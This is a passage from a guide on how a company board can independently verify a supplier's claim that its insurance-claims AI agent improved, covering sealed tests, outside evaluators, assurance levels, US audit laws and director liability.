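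The evidence for the rule is narrow. It comes from one platform and a benchmark rather than live customers, and prompt changes were the only kind the researchers tested from start to finish. The insurer's agent also makes decisions with larger consequences than many of the benchmark tasks, so the insurer may reasonably want a person to approve every new version.

Suppose the new version receives half of the non-injury claims and the insurer discovers a serious fault after 30 days. By then the new version has decided about 1,560 claims. At the rates in the second sealed test, about 94 of those decisions are wrong where the old version would have been right. Restoring the old version protects later customers but doesn't correct those 94 decisions, so the insurer needs a list of every claim the new version decided. It can run them all through the old version and send every disagreement to a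 handler, who can reopen a refusal or correct a payment. Some harm will remain, such as the interest a customer paid on money borrowed for repairs.

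## Organising independent review

So far the insurer's own validators have done nearly all the checking. They did not build the agent, but their employer chose it, and the manager who pushed for the purchase may also decide their promotions. The supplier could object that its customer picks the cases and employs the people who mark the answers. A reviewer whom neither side controls can address both concerns, if given enough access to check what the two sides say.

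### Who can do the review

| Reviewer | What it can establish | Access it needs | What threatens its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate team inside, such as the validators | Whether the new version beats the old one on the organisation's own cases | Frozen copies of both versions, closed cases, and staff to decide them | Managers who want the project to succeed |
| Internal audit | Whether everyone followed the claim form and acceptance rule, and whether a sample of results survives re-performance | All internal records, and the supplier's records under the contract | Executives who set its budget |
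| Outside technical evaluator | Whether the gain survives tests that the evaluator designs | The ability to run both versions, full logs, and the scores of discarded candidates | Fees, hope of future access, and a supplier's control over publication |
| Assurance firm | Whether a written statement about the gain is fair, under a professional standard | The claim form, full records, and interviews with staff | Fees, and other services it sells to the same client |

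An outside technical evaluator is the best choice when the doubt concerns the agent itself. ARC Prize did this for GPT-6 Astra when it ran the model and published 62.7% beside 99.9%. An assurance firm suits a board that needs a formal opinion to show a regulator. Its staff know how to test records but may know little about language models, so the firm may need a technical evaluator as its expert. In *What boards should demand from AI*, Legara advises boards to consider an outside audit as well as an internal one when a system significantly affects customers.

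Who hires the evaluator also matters, because a supplier that does the hiring usually picks the question and the cases. Even an honest review may then be irrelevant to the insurer's storm claims. The supplier can also hire several reviewers and show customers only the most favourable report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. It also calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and for a waiting period when people move between auditors and AI companies. These proposals are for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, but much of what they recommend also applies to a firm that buys an agent.

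### The steps of an engagement

The insurer decides to hire an outside evaluator and have internal audit oversee the review. The claim form already defines the claim, so the engagement letter only has to state that the evaluator will check whether the validators followed the form and whether the 3-point gain is correct. The letter also sets aside a few days for unexpected findings. An evaluator who found the undisclosed base model but had no time to investigate it would have to leave the most important question unanswered. Brundage's team also wants auditors to be free to adjust the scope and choose their own measures, because a company can choose measures that flatter it.

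The supplier will worry that giving the evaluator access could expose its trade secrets. The evaluator can read sensitive files at the supplier's office without taking copies, or the supplier can show them to one or two named people under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share. Those would be a poor fit here, because the evaluator would be using one AI system's report to check another's. Whatever access the two sides agree on, the evaluator should list in the final report everything it asked for and did not get.

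The sealed test needs a custodian. The insurer gives the job to internal audit, which has no part in building or choosing the agent.

1. The custodian draws the claims, stores them with the handlers' answers, and logs everyone who opens the file.
2. Before the test, the custodian sends the supplier a hash of the file, and the supplier sends hashes of both frozen versions. Neither side can then change anything without the other finding out.
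3. The custodian releases the claims only when both versions are in place, and the validators run the test on the insurer's own servers.
4. After the test, the supplier learns the overall result but does not see the claims.

The third step has a weak point if the agent depends on a rented language model, because the text of each claim still goes to the company that runs the model. The contract has to forbid that company from keeping the text or passing it to the supplier, and the insurer cannot easily check that the company complies. A test also becomes less well sealed each time the insurer uses it.

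The parties should agree on publication rights before anyone knows the result. According to Brundage et al., developers usually give outside assessors access under private, one-off contracts, and can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The insurer's contract gives the supplier ten working days to correct factual errors but no veto. The board gets the full report, and the supplier may quote the conclusion only alongside the version, the date and the interval. If the supplier misquotes it, the evaluator may publish a correction. The insurer also records the engagement before it starts, so that nobody can quietly drop an unfavourable review.

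The supplier may dispute individual answers, but it has to see the claims to do so, and any claim it sees is no longer sealed. The custodian therefore releases disputed claims only after the result is final, and never uses them again. The disputed claims must include some that counted in the new version's favour as well as some that counted against it. A senior handler from outside the project, whom both sides accept, rules on each one without knowing which version gave which answer.

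Finally, the report needs to state when its conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically once a key assumption behind them stops being true. They would combine periodic deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. In the insurer's case, the conclusion lapses when the base model, notes, tools, prompt or code changes.

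The supply of cases also limits how often the insurer can repeat the whole exercise. Each test on injury claims uses about eight months' supply of fresh claims, so the insurer can run that part only about once a year.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long had to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information, allows two levels of assurance. Legara compares reasonable assurance, the higher level, to a financial audit, and limited assurance to a review.

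A practitioner giving reasonable assurance states an opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects, while one giving limited assurance reports only that they found nothing to suggest it was materially wrong. A mistake is material if it could change the decision of someone relying on the statement.

The extent of the checking explains much of the difference. In the second sealed test, one version was right and the other wrong on 225 of the 1,500 claims, and these claims produced the whole 3-point gain. If 15 of the 135 claims recorded as newly right were still wrong, the true gain would be 2 points, which is below the insurer's minimum, so the error would be material. A reviewer who rechecked 25 of the 225 claims at random would have an 84% chance of finding at least one of these errors. Rechecking 60 would raise the chance to more than 99%. ISAE 3000 sets no such numbers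 and leaves the practitioner to judge how much work each level needs.

At either level, the opinion would cover only the result on those 1,500 closed claims, not next year's performance.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-level scale, designed for safety and security claims made by companies at or near the frontier. The question of how much a reviewer has to take on trust, however, arises with any supplier.

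AI Assurance Level 1 reflects the best current practice in AI auditing, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines the company as a whole. Brundage's team wants the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon. At level 3, the auditor would take even less for granted. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Brundage's team judges that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

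Applied to the insurer's case, the two scales would support roughly these conclusions.

| Level | What the reviewer could conclude about the 3-point gain |
|---|---|
| Limited assurance | We found nothing to suggest that the reported gain is materially wrong |
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the reported gain is correct in all material respects under the claim form |
| AI Assurance Level 1 | The new version scored 3 points higher, if the supplier described both versions accurately |
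| AI Assurance Level 2 | The supplier's internal records also support its description of the versions |
| AI Assurance Level 3 | The result holds with few remaining assumptions about the supplier's systems and processes |
| AI Assurance Level 4 | The result holds, and the supplier has not deceived us in any way that matters |

Reviewers at level 1 might well have accepted the supplier's written confirmation that only the memory had changed. A level 2 review would probably have included the run logs, which contained the name of the new base model. If the supplier had falsified the logs too, the insurer would have needed a level 4 review, which nobody can yet provide.

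The scales don't convert into each other. An accountant could give reasonable assurance on a narrow statement about one spreadsheet, while a level 2 audit might cover a whole company and still leave some questions open. A board that hears "assured" should ask which statement the reviewer examined and at which level.

### What governments now require

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent review. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Cooley (2026) interprets it as a move from self-reported compliance to outside verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Very few companies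 are that large, and the Act does not cover firms that only use AI.

The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer must supply all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but may insist on reading-room rules, such as limits on copying and note-taking. The auditor reports on compliance, material deviations and internal controls, and names everyone who took part. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

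DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The act does exempt unredacted copies the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might have some.

The audit covers how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The audit could therefore expose a misleading statement about such a risk, but not a false report that a new model handles insurance claims more accurately.

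California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate reviewers but do not require anyone to hire one. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. A covered audit is one that examines controls a company needs to comply with California law, so a private test of whether an agent improved would normally fall outside the definition. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is still a useful checklist for any contract with a reviewer.

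- An auditor may not examine a system or control that it designed, built or operated for the client.
- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the client while working on the audit.
- A person who had material responsibility for the subject at the client must wait 12 months before auditing it.
- The report has to state what the auditor did not assess, and where it lacked evidence or access.
- The auditor keeps the supporting documents for at least 10 years.

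Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only during the audit, so an auditor can still hope for a job with the client afterwards. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards.

The other law, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No company has to use one, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An ordinary business could eventually choose a reviewer from the designated organisations, which may help if it can't judge reviewers' technical skill itself. When the state designates a reviewer, it does not endorse the AI systems that reviewer assesses.

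The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies committed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

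The companies that signed the accord have since set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. Jay Clayton, who leads the government's task force on AI, said in October that it was considering mandatory incident reports from developers (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027.

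Laboratories have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. They can watch a model change from week to week, which a visiting auditor cannot. But working with the staff every day can make it harder to criticise them, so the agreement needs to specify who can dismiss the evaluator and what the evaluator may publish.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it reach a company that only uses AI? |
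|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest frontier developers | No |
| California AB 1405 | Sellers of audits that concern compliance with state law | Only if it buys such an audit |
| California SB 813 | The state agency, and reviewers that seek designation | Only if it chooses to use a designated reviewer |
| White House accord | Six companies, by promise | No |
| Embedded evaluators | The laboratories that pledged to host them | No |

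None of these measures would give the insurer an independent check of its supplier's claim. A supplier that builds its agent on a model from one of the six signatories may mention that signatory's auditor in its sales material. But that auditor checks the signatory's safety controls, and will never have seen the supplier's notes, tools or claims.

### What happened in New York City

New York City has required a third-party audit for hiring software since 2023, although DLA Piper calls the Illinois act the only AI law in the United States with such a requirement. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups,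 but no particular result makes the tool illegal under this law.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators examine 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit report, and only 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply, so a missing report may mean that the employer broke the law, that the law doesn't cover its software, or that it uses none. Outsiders can't tell which, and this problem gives the paper its title.

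Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not created an effective system of audits. Auditors struggled to get data, and people disagreed about who qualified as an auditor.

A tool could also treat every group alike and still be no better than chance at finding good employees, and a published bias audit would not reveal this. The insurer avoids the same gap by specifying in the claim form the question to be answered. Its contract also counts every change to the agent, whether or not the supplier thinks it matters, so the supplier cannot make the decision that New York left to employers.

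### Objections to outside review

The oldest objection to audits is that the company pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

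The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the payment mattered. It does suggest that the American rules are modest. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, and California's standards for designated reviewers will take the same point into account, but the company may still pick its auditor and decide whether to rehire it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The insurer is better placed than a factory, because it pays for the review and also loses money if the gain is false. The board's audit committee appoints the evaluator and approves the fee, to protect the evaluator from the managers who chose the agent.

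Another objection is that auditors lack the skill or the access to find anything. Legara accepts that auditors' competence in AI is uneven and that methods for auditing AI are still maturing. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, but a firm can meet it without having run an ablation. The insurer can test candidates directly. It already has records with known faults, including six missing claims and an undisclosed base model, so it can remove the names and give each candidate a day to review them. A reviewer who misses both faults is unlikely to find new ones. Poor access is harder to fix, because the supplier may refuse to grant it. The insurer should settle access before it signs the main contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

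People also worry that a certificate will replace scrutiny. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, covers a company's procedures for managing AI, so a company can hold a certificate even if its latest update made the agent worse. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that an early version of the California bill would have let courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. A board can treat a review the same way, and can start with the list of things the reviewer could not check, then read the conclusion.

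Cost is the hardest objection to answer for a small firm. The insurer saves £144,000 a year from a 3-point gain, which can pay for a lot of checking. A firm with a tenth as many similar claims, 4,000 a year, would save £14,400 from the same gain. A full assurance engagement could easily cost more than that, in which case the firm would do better to keep the old version than to pay for proof that the new one is better.

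### An arrangement for a small organisation

The smaller firm can reduce the cost by paying people to examine only the claims on which the two versions disagree. Suppose it runs both versions on 1,000 closed claims that the supplier has never held, and they disagree on 15%. Handlers then need to decide only 150 claims. If two handlers each spend 15 minutes on each claim, the work takes about 75 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. The 95% interval for the gain would be about 2.4 percentage points either side of the estimate, the same as if they had decided every claim. This method doesn't show how accurate either version is, since both could be wrong on claims where they agree. The handlers should therefore check a few dozen of those too.

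1. Someone outside the project, such as the finance manager, keeps the list of closed claims and acts as custodian.
2. The firm hires an outside technical evaluator for three days, at a fixed fee that it pays itself.
3. On the first day, the evaluator draws the 1,000 claims at random from the full list and checks which base model each version uses.
4. The firm runs both versions, and the handlers decide the claims on which they differ without knowing which version gave which answer.
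5. On the second day, the evaluator traces 60 of those results from the saved answers to the final total, looks for missing claims and recalculates the gain.
6. On the third day, the evaluator writes two pages for the owner or the board, including what remains unchecked.

At £1,000 a day for the evaluator and £40 an hour for the handlers, the review costs about £6,000. That is worthwhile if the supplier promises an 8-point improvement, worth £38,400 a year to this firm, but not if it promises a one-point improvement, worth £4,800 a year.

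Some of the work is the same for every customer, such as checking how many candidates the supplier discarded and whether its logs are complete. Ten small customers could hire one evaluator to examine the supplier's records and split the bill, perhaps through a trade association. Each customer would still need to test the agent on its own claims. Between yearly visits, the custodian can rerun the two versions whenever the supplier reports a change or a new model name appears in the logs, and call the evaluator back early if the versions' results differ much more often than before.

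## Deciding whether to accept the claim

The more harm a wrong decision could do, the more evidence a board should ask for. The table gives a reasonable minimum at three levels of stakes.

| Evidence | Internal drafting aid | Customer-facing agent | System that decides on credit, health or employment | Where the practice comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100 pairs of drafts, which staff judge without knowing the version | Both versions on sealed cases, with the minimum gain fixed first | The same, plus a separate test for each group that errors could seriously harm | Established: US bank guidance recommends thresholds set in advance |
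| Ablation | None | Only if the supplier charges for the learning or promises more of it | Always | Established in research; its use in purchasing is a suggestion |
| Grader check | None, because staff do the judging | Compare the grader with people's decisions, separately for each version | People decide every test case, and someone else rechecks a sample | Established in research; the levels are a suggestion |
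| Record audit | Keep the old version and a note of what changed | Trace a sample of results to the logs and look for missing cases | An outsider also repeats a sample of the runs | Established in financial auditing; its use on agents' logs is a suggestion |
| Live trial | Staff can switch back at any time | A silent run, then a random share of cases | A silent run, then people make every decision; a random share only where lawful and safe | Established in medicine and online software; the order is a suggestion |
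| Reviewer | A colleague who did not build or choose the tool | Validators outside the project, checked by internal audit | An outside evaluator with access to both versions and the discarded results | New York City requires outside audits of hiring software, but only for bias |

No regulator or professional body has adopted this table. The last column lists practices that people in some field already follow. How much evidence to require at each level is a judgement, and a firm that knows its own risks may reasonably choose differently.

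The same agent can belong at two levels, depending on the task. The insurer's agent is an ordinary customer-facing system when it handles a claim for a broken window, but when it handles injury claims, it needs the evidence in the column for credit, health and employment.

### Accept, reject or leave undecided

Accepting a claim means that the board will rely on the new version for the cases named on the claim form, not that it endorses the supplier's figure or explanation. Rejecting a claim means that the board finds the evidence counts against the claim as written, though a narrower claim may still be true.

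Rejection should be common. In *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide for company directors, Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025) say it is realistic for 15% to 25% of AI pilots to reach full use. They treat it as a warning sign when leaders are reluctant to stop failing pilots, or when several pilots run without success thresholds set in advance.

A claim is undecided when the test could not settle it. People easily mistake this for a weak yes, especially if the measured gain is positive, and the new version goes live because nobody rejected it. Leaving a claim undecided is a choice to keep the old version, which means missing an improvement if the new one is better. The board should therefore record it like any other decision, with the result so far, the evidence that would settle the matter, the person who will get it and a deadline. If the deadline passes without that evidence, it is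 sensible to treat the claim as rejected, since the supplier otherwise has little reason to finish the work.

The record also stops a supplier from repeating the test until one passes by chance. If the true gain exactly equals the minimum, each test has a 2.5% chance of producing an interval wholly above that minimum, and five tests have a 12% chance of producing at least one such interval. A board that sees only the fifth result can't tell that the supplier ran four earlier tests.

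### The insurer's decision

The outside evaluator confirms the validators' overall result, a gain of about 3 points, which on its own would leave the claim undecided.

The full test on injury claims takes about eight months, so before marking any, the validators had scheduled one early check after 150 claims to catch a serious fall in accuracy. The old version gets 117 of the 150 right (78%) and the new one 105 (70%). The new version gets eight claims right that the old one got wrong, and 20 wrong that the old one got right. Accuracy falls by 8 points, with a 95% interval for the change of about −15 to −1. The whole interval is below zero, so under the acceptance rule the board rejects the claim of improvement. The extra check makes a false alarm more likely, but a false alarm would only leave the old version in place.

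The supplier then submits a narrower claim, that the new version is better on household claims that involve no injuries, even with its notes switched off. The ablation had shown that the notes helped little, and they probably cost more than they save.

Without the notes, the new version costs no more per claim than the old one. The remaining costs total £90,000, made up of £72,000 for testing and changing over and £18,000 for the handlers' time on the extra test. The insurer receives 38,000 claims without injuries a year, and each percentage point of accuracy on them saves £45,600 a year, so a gain of 2 points covers the costs in the first year. Compliance writes this 2-point minimum into a new form before the test begins.

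The validators test the update on the eight-week silent run, because the supplier has never seen those insurance claims and they reflect the current mix, which has a higher share of subsidence. Of the 5,850 without injuries, the new version gets 532 right that the old version got wrong, and 345 wrong that the old version got right. The gain is 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from 2.2 to 4.2, so the narrower claim of improvement passes.

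The board accepts the new version for claims without injuries, starting with a small random share of them, and keeps the old version for injury claims. But the old version got 22% of injury claims wrong, which would be about 440 bad decisions a year if there were 2,000 such claims. The board therefore requires a handler to approve every refusal of an injury claim.

The insurer also repeated the agent's figures on its website and now has to correct them. The board paper covers all of this in half a page.

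> We ask the board to approve the new version of the household claims agent, with its learned notes switched off, for claims without injuries. The old version should continue to handle injury claims, and a handler should approve every refusal. The supplier reported that accuracy rose from 81% to 89% because the agent learned from 12,000 past claims. We found a gain of about 3 points, mostly from a newer base model, and have not shown that past claims caused any of it. On 5,850 new claims without injuries, accuracy rose by 3.2 points (95% interval 2.2 to 4.2), above our minimum of 2. On 150 injury claims, it fell by 8 points. The change should save about £146,000 a year, after one-off costs of £90,000. We do not know how customers will react to the new version's decisions or how long the gain will last, but we can restore the old version at any time. Our website should now say, "In a test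 on 5,850 household claims without injuries, our updated claims agent made about 3 more correct decisions in every 100." It should not mention learning. The head of claims will bring this decision back to the board if the base model, the grader or the mix of claims changes, or after any serious incident.

### Questions for a director without technical training

A director can test a paper like this by asking a few direct questions, without following the statistics. A good answer usually refers to something the director could ask to see. Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of the oversight, and direct questions help to prevent it.

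| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Better than what? | "Than a frozen copy of the old version, on the same 5,850 claims" | "It's 89% accurate" |
| Which decisions got worse? | "345 of them, and injury claims as a group" | "Accuracy went up overall" |
| What else changed? | "The base model, which explains most of the gain" | "The supplier says nothing did" |
| How many versions did the supplier try? | "Sixteen sets of notes, so we ignored its score and used new claims" | "They sent us the best one" |
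| Who decided which answers were right? | "Two senior handlers, who didn't know which version had answered" | "The supplier's grader, and it's very reliable" |
| What result would have made you say no? | "A gain below 2 points. We wrote that down before the test" | "We were confident from the start" |
| How do we undo it? | "We restore the old copy and recheck every claim on this list" | "We tell the agent to reverse its last change" |
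| What has nobody checked? | "How customers will respond, and the model's weights" | "Nothing, it's all covered" |

The last question is probably the most useful. Every test leaves something out, so a presenter who can't name a gap either hasn't looked for one or doesn't want to discuss it.

### What reopens a decision

A board approves a system as it worked on a particular day. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach notes that a system can keep its approval and its paperwork while its practical role changes. She advises boards to treat major model updates, changes of provider and new connections to other software as possible reasons to reopen an approval.

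A new base model requires a new comparison. The insurer should not rely on the supplier to announce a model change, so the validators can rerun the same 200 old claims through the version in service each week. Ordinary variation would change about 8 of the results. Sixteen or more changes would justify an investigation, because that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

Changing the grader changes what the agent's scores mean, even though the agent is the same. The validators should run the old and new graders on the same saved answers before comparing this month's score with last month's.

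If the mix of cases changes, the validators may only need to recalculate the gain. For example, if storms double the share of roof claims, they can reweight the existing results, as they did for subsidence. They need a new test only if the reweighted gain falls below the minimum, or if the results include too few roof claims to tell whether it does.

After a serious incident, the insurer should first stop the new version from handling that kind of claim, then run the same claim through the old version. If the old version makes the same mistake, going back to it won't help, and both versions need fixing.

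Erpenbach also describes how a tool introduced to support a decision can end up making it, because people defer to the tool and sign off as a formality. No software log would record this change. The insurer's handlers now approve refusals of injury claims. If they approve nearly all the refusals within seconds, the agent is in effect deciding those claims, and the board should look again.

Rejected and undecided claims can reopen too. If the supplier fixes the fault in how the system handles injury claims, it can submit the corrected version with a new form for testing on fresh cases.

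### What directors answer for

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have a lot of influence over what directors must do. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious legal and other central risks, and then to monitor it. They can be liable if they set up no such system or consciously ignore the one they have.

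The standard is hard for a plaintiff to meet. In January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, five years after two crashes killed 346 people. Stockholders sued, arguing that the board had ignored dozens of warnings. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case on 13 August in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Even gross negligence would not have been enough, because liability requires bad faith. A warning counts as a red flag only if the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty.

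Zurn also separated business risk, on which courts largely defer to directors, from compliance with the law. Approving an agent that turns out to be slightly less accurate would normally be a business risk. Compliance would be at issue if the board learned that the agent was refusing claims unlawfully and left it running to protect the savings. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, contrast Boeing with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. In that case, the court found it reasonable to infer bad faith from the bank's year-and-a-half delay in ending illegal practices, which had given it time to plan for the lost revenue. A board can therefore reasonably remain undecided about whether an agent has improved, but it is dangerous to remain undecided about whether the agent is breaking the law.

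Nobody yet knows how Delaware courts will apply any of this to AI. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) argues that directors have no settled compliance baseline to rely on, and that even well-run companies may lack the minimum reporting system because they have adopted AI so quickly.

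The duty requires far less than the evidence in the table of stakes. A board that reads regular reports on its agent, asks questions and keeps minutes has probably met the duty, but could still be quite wrong about whether the agent improved.

Directors face more legal risk when they make the claim themselves. In *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak ("Itzik") On, et al*, McCormick (2026) ruled on a case involving Movado, a start-up whose phone app supposedly used AI to analyse people's movements and plan their rehabilitation. An investor lent the company $250,000 after seeing a presentation that described the app in the present tense, although no working product existed. The chairman, who had reviewed and sent the presentation, said that management had supplied the information and that he was "not a technical person". McCormick rejected this excuse because a reasonable person in his position would at least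 have known whether the technology worked before asking investors for millions. She found him and his sister, the co-chief executive, liable for fraud.

That ruling suggests that a director should ask the eight questions before repeating a supplier's figures to investors. It doesn't make every non-technical director responsible for those figures, because the man in the case had personally solicited the money and McCormick did not decide the separate claim about his duties as a director.

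### What companies answer for when they advertise an improvement

The closest case to the insurer's website involves Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing in the United States, put the true figure at 53%, according to Benesch. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* attributes the gap to the tool's training data, which was almost entirely academic writing, and the tool did badly on anything else. Workado had advertised a score that was accurate for one kind of writing as if it applied to all writing.

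Workado paid no fine. The final order of August 2025 lets it make accuracy claims only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, according to Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising*. Workado must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC for four years. It remains unclear what evidence is good enough. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects the standard to require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

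These rules also protect business buyers. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, Fleischaker (2026) notes that many of the FTC's recent cases concern claims made to other businesses, and that the same standards apply however sophisticated the buyer is. The FTC has also charged vendors that supplied deceptive marketing material for others to use. If an American insurer repeated its supplier's 89% figure to customers, both companies could face legal trouble.

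Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC brings fewer cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. Everything-PR (2026), a trade publication, reports that the largest judgments in recent AI cases involved promises of earnings, not claims about accuracy.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, brings similar cases. In 2024, two investment advisers settled over AI capabilities that the SEC said they did not have. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). Individuals can be penalized too. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, went to prison for a year and a day after the government accused him of inventing results for its AI fraud detector. Seward & Kissel (2024) report another settlement that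 named a board member as well as the chief executive.

Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, allegedly told investors that its AI completed 93% to 97% of purchases, when contractors in call centres were placing the orders by hand. He has pleaded not guilty. The case was still at an early stage in June 2026 and may go to trial.

Most of these companies allegedly sold something that did not exist or barely worked. None of the cases involves a company that advertised a real 3-point gain as 8 points, and a regulator might well consider that exaggeration too small to pursue. The insurer still needs to correct its website, because it now has evidence that the figure is wrong. Fleischaker advises companies to keep the test records that support a claim from the time they make it. An insurer outside the United States should check its own country's advertising and company law,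 which may be stricter.

### When a lighter check is enough

Demanding a lot of evidence also does harm. If the insurer had insisted on finishing the injury test before using the new version anywhere, it would have waited about eight months. Each month, the old version would have made about 100 more wrong decisions than the new one on claims without injuries, and over the whole wait the insurer would have missed out on nearly £100,000 in savings. The customers who received those wrong decisions would also have been harmed, without knowing why.

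Strict rules also exclude good versions. Suppose the true gain is 4 points and the minimum is 3. The new version would pass a test on 1,500 claims only about 17% of the time, and in most other cases the claim of improvement would remain undecided. An agent that already works tends to improve in small steps, so a firm that applies this rule to every update could miss most of them. Sandlin and colleagues find that many organisations have pilots that never reach production, and advise boards to protect promising ones from premature cuts.

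These costs justify requiring more evidence when the stakes are higher, and splitting a claim when only part of it is dangerous, but they don't justify taking the supplier's word. The insurer's own tests cost money, but they stopped it from paying £72,000 a year for notes that may do nothing and from making about 160 more wrong decisions a year on injury claims.

A lighter check is enough when a person sees each output before it has any effect, mistakes are easy to fix, and the old version is still available. For a tool that drafts internal emails, staff can compare 100 pairs of drafts without knowing which version wrote which, and the firm can adopt the new version if they prefer it in at least 60 pairs. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would reach 60 about 3% of the time. At five minutes a pair, the test takes about eight hours. People sometimes prefer a fluent draft with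 a wrong date, so someone should also check the facts in a few of the drafts.

If the firm later lets the tool send emails to customers by itself, or wants to advertise the improvement, the 100 drafts are no longer enough.
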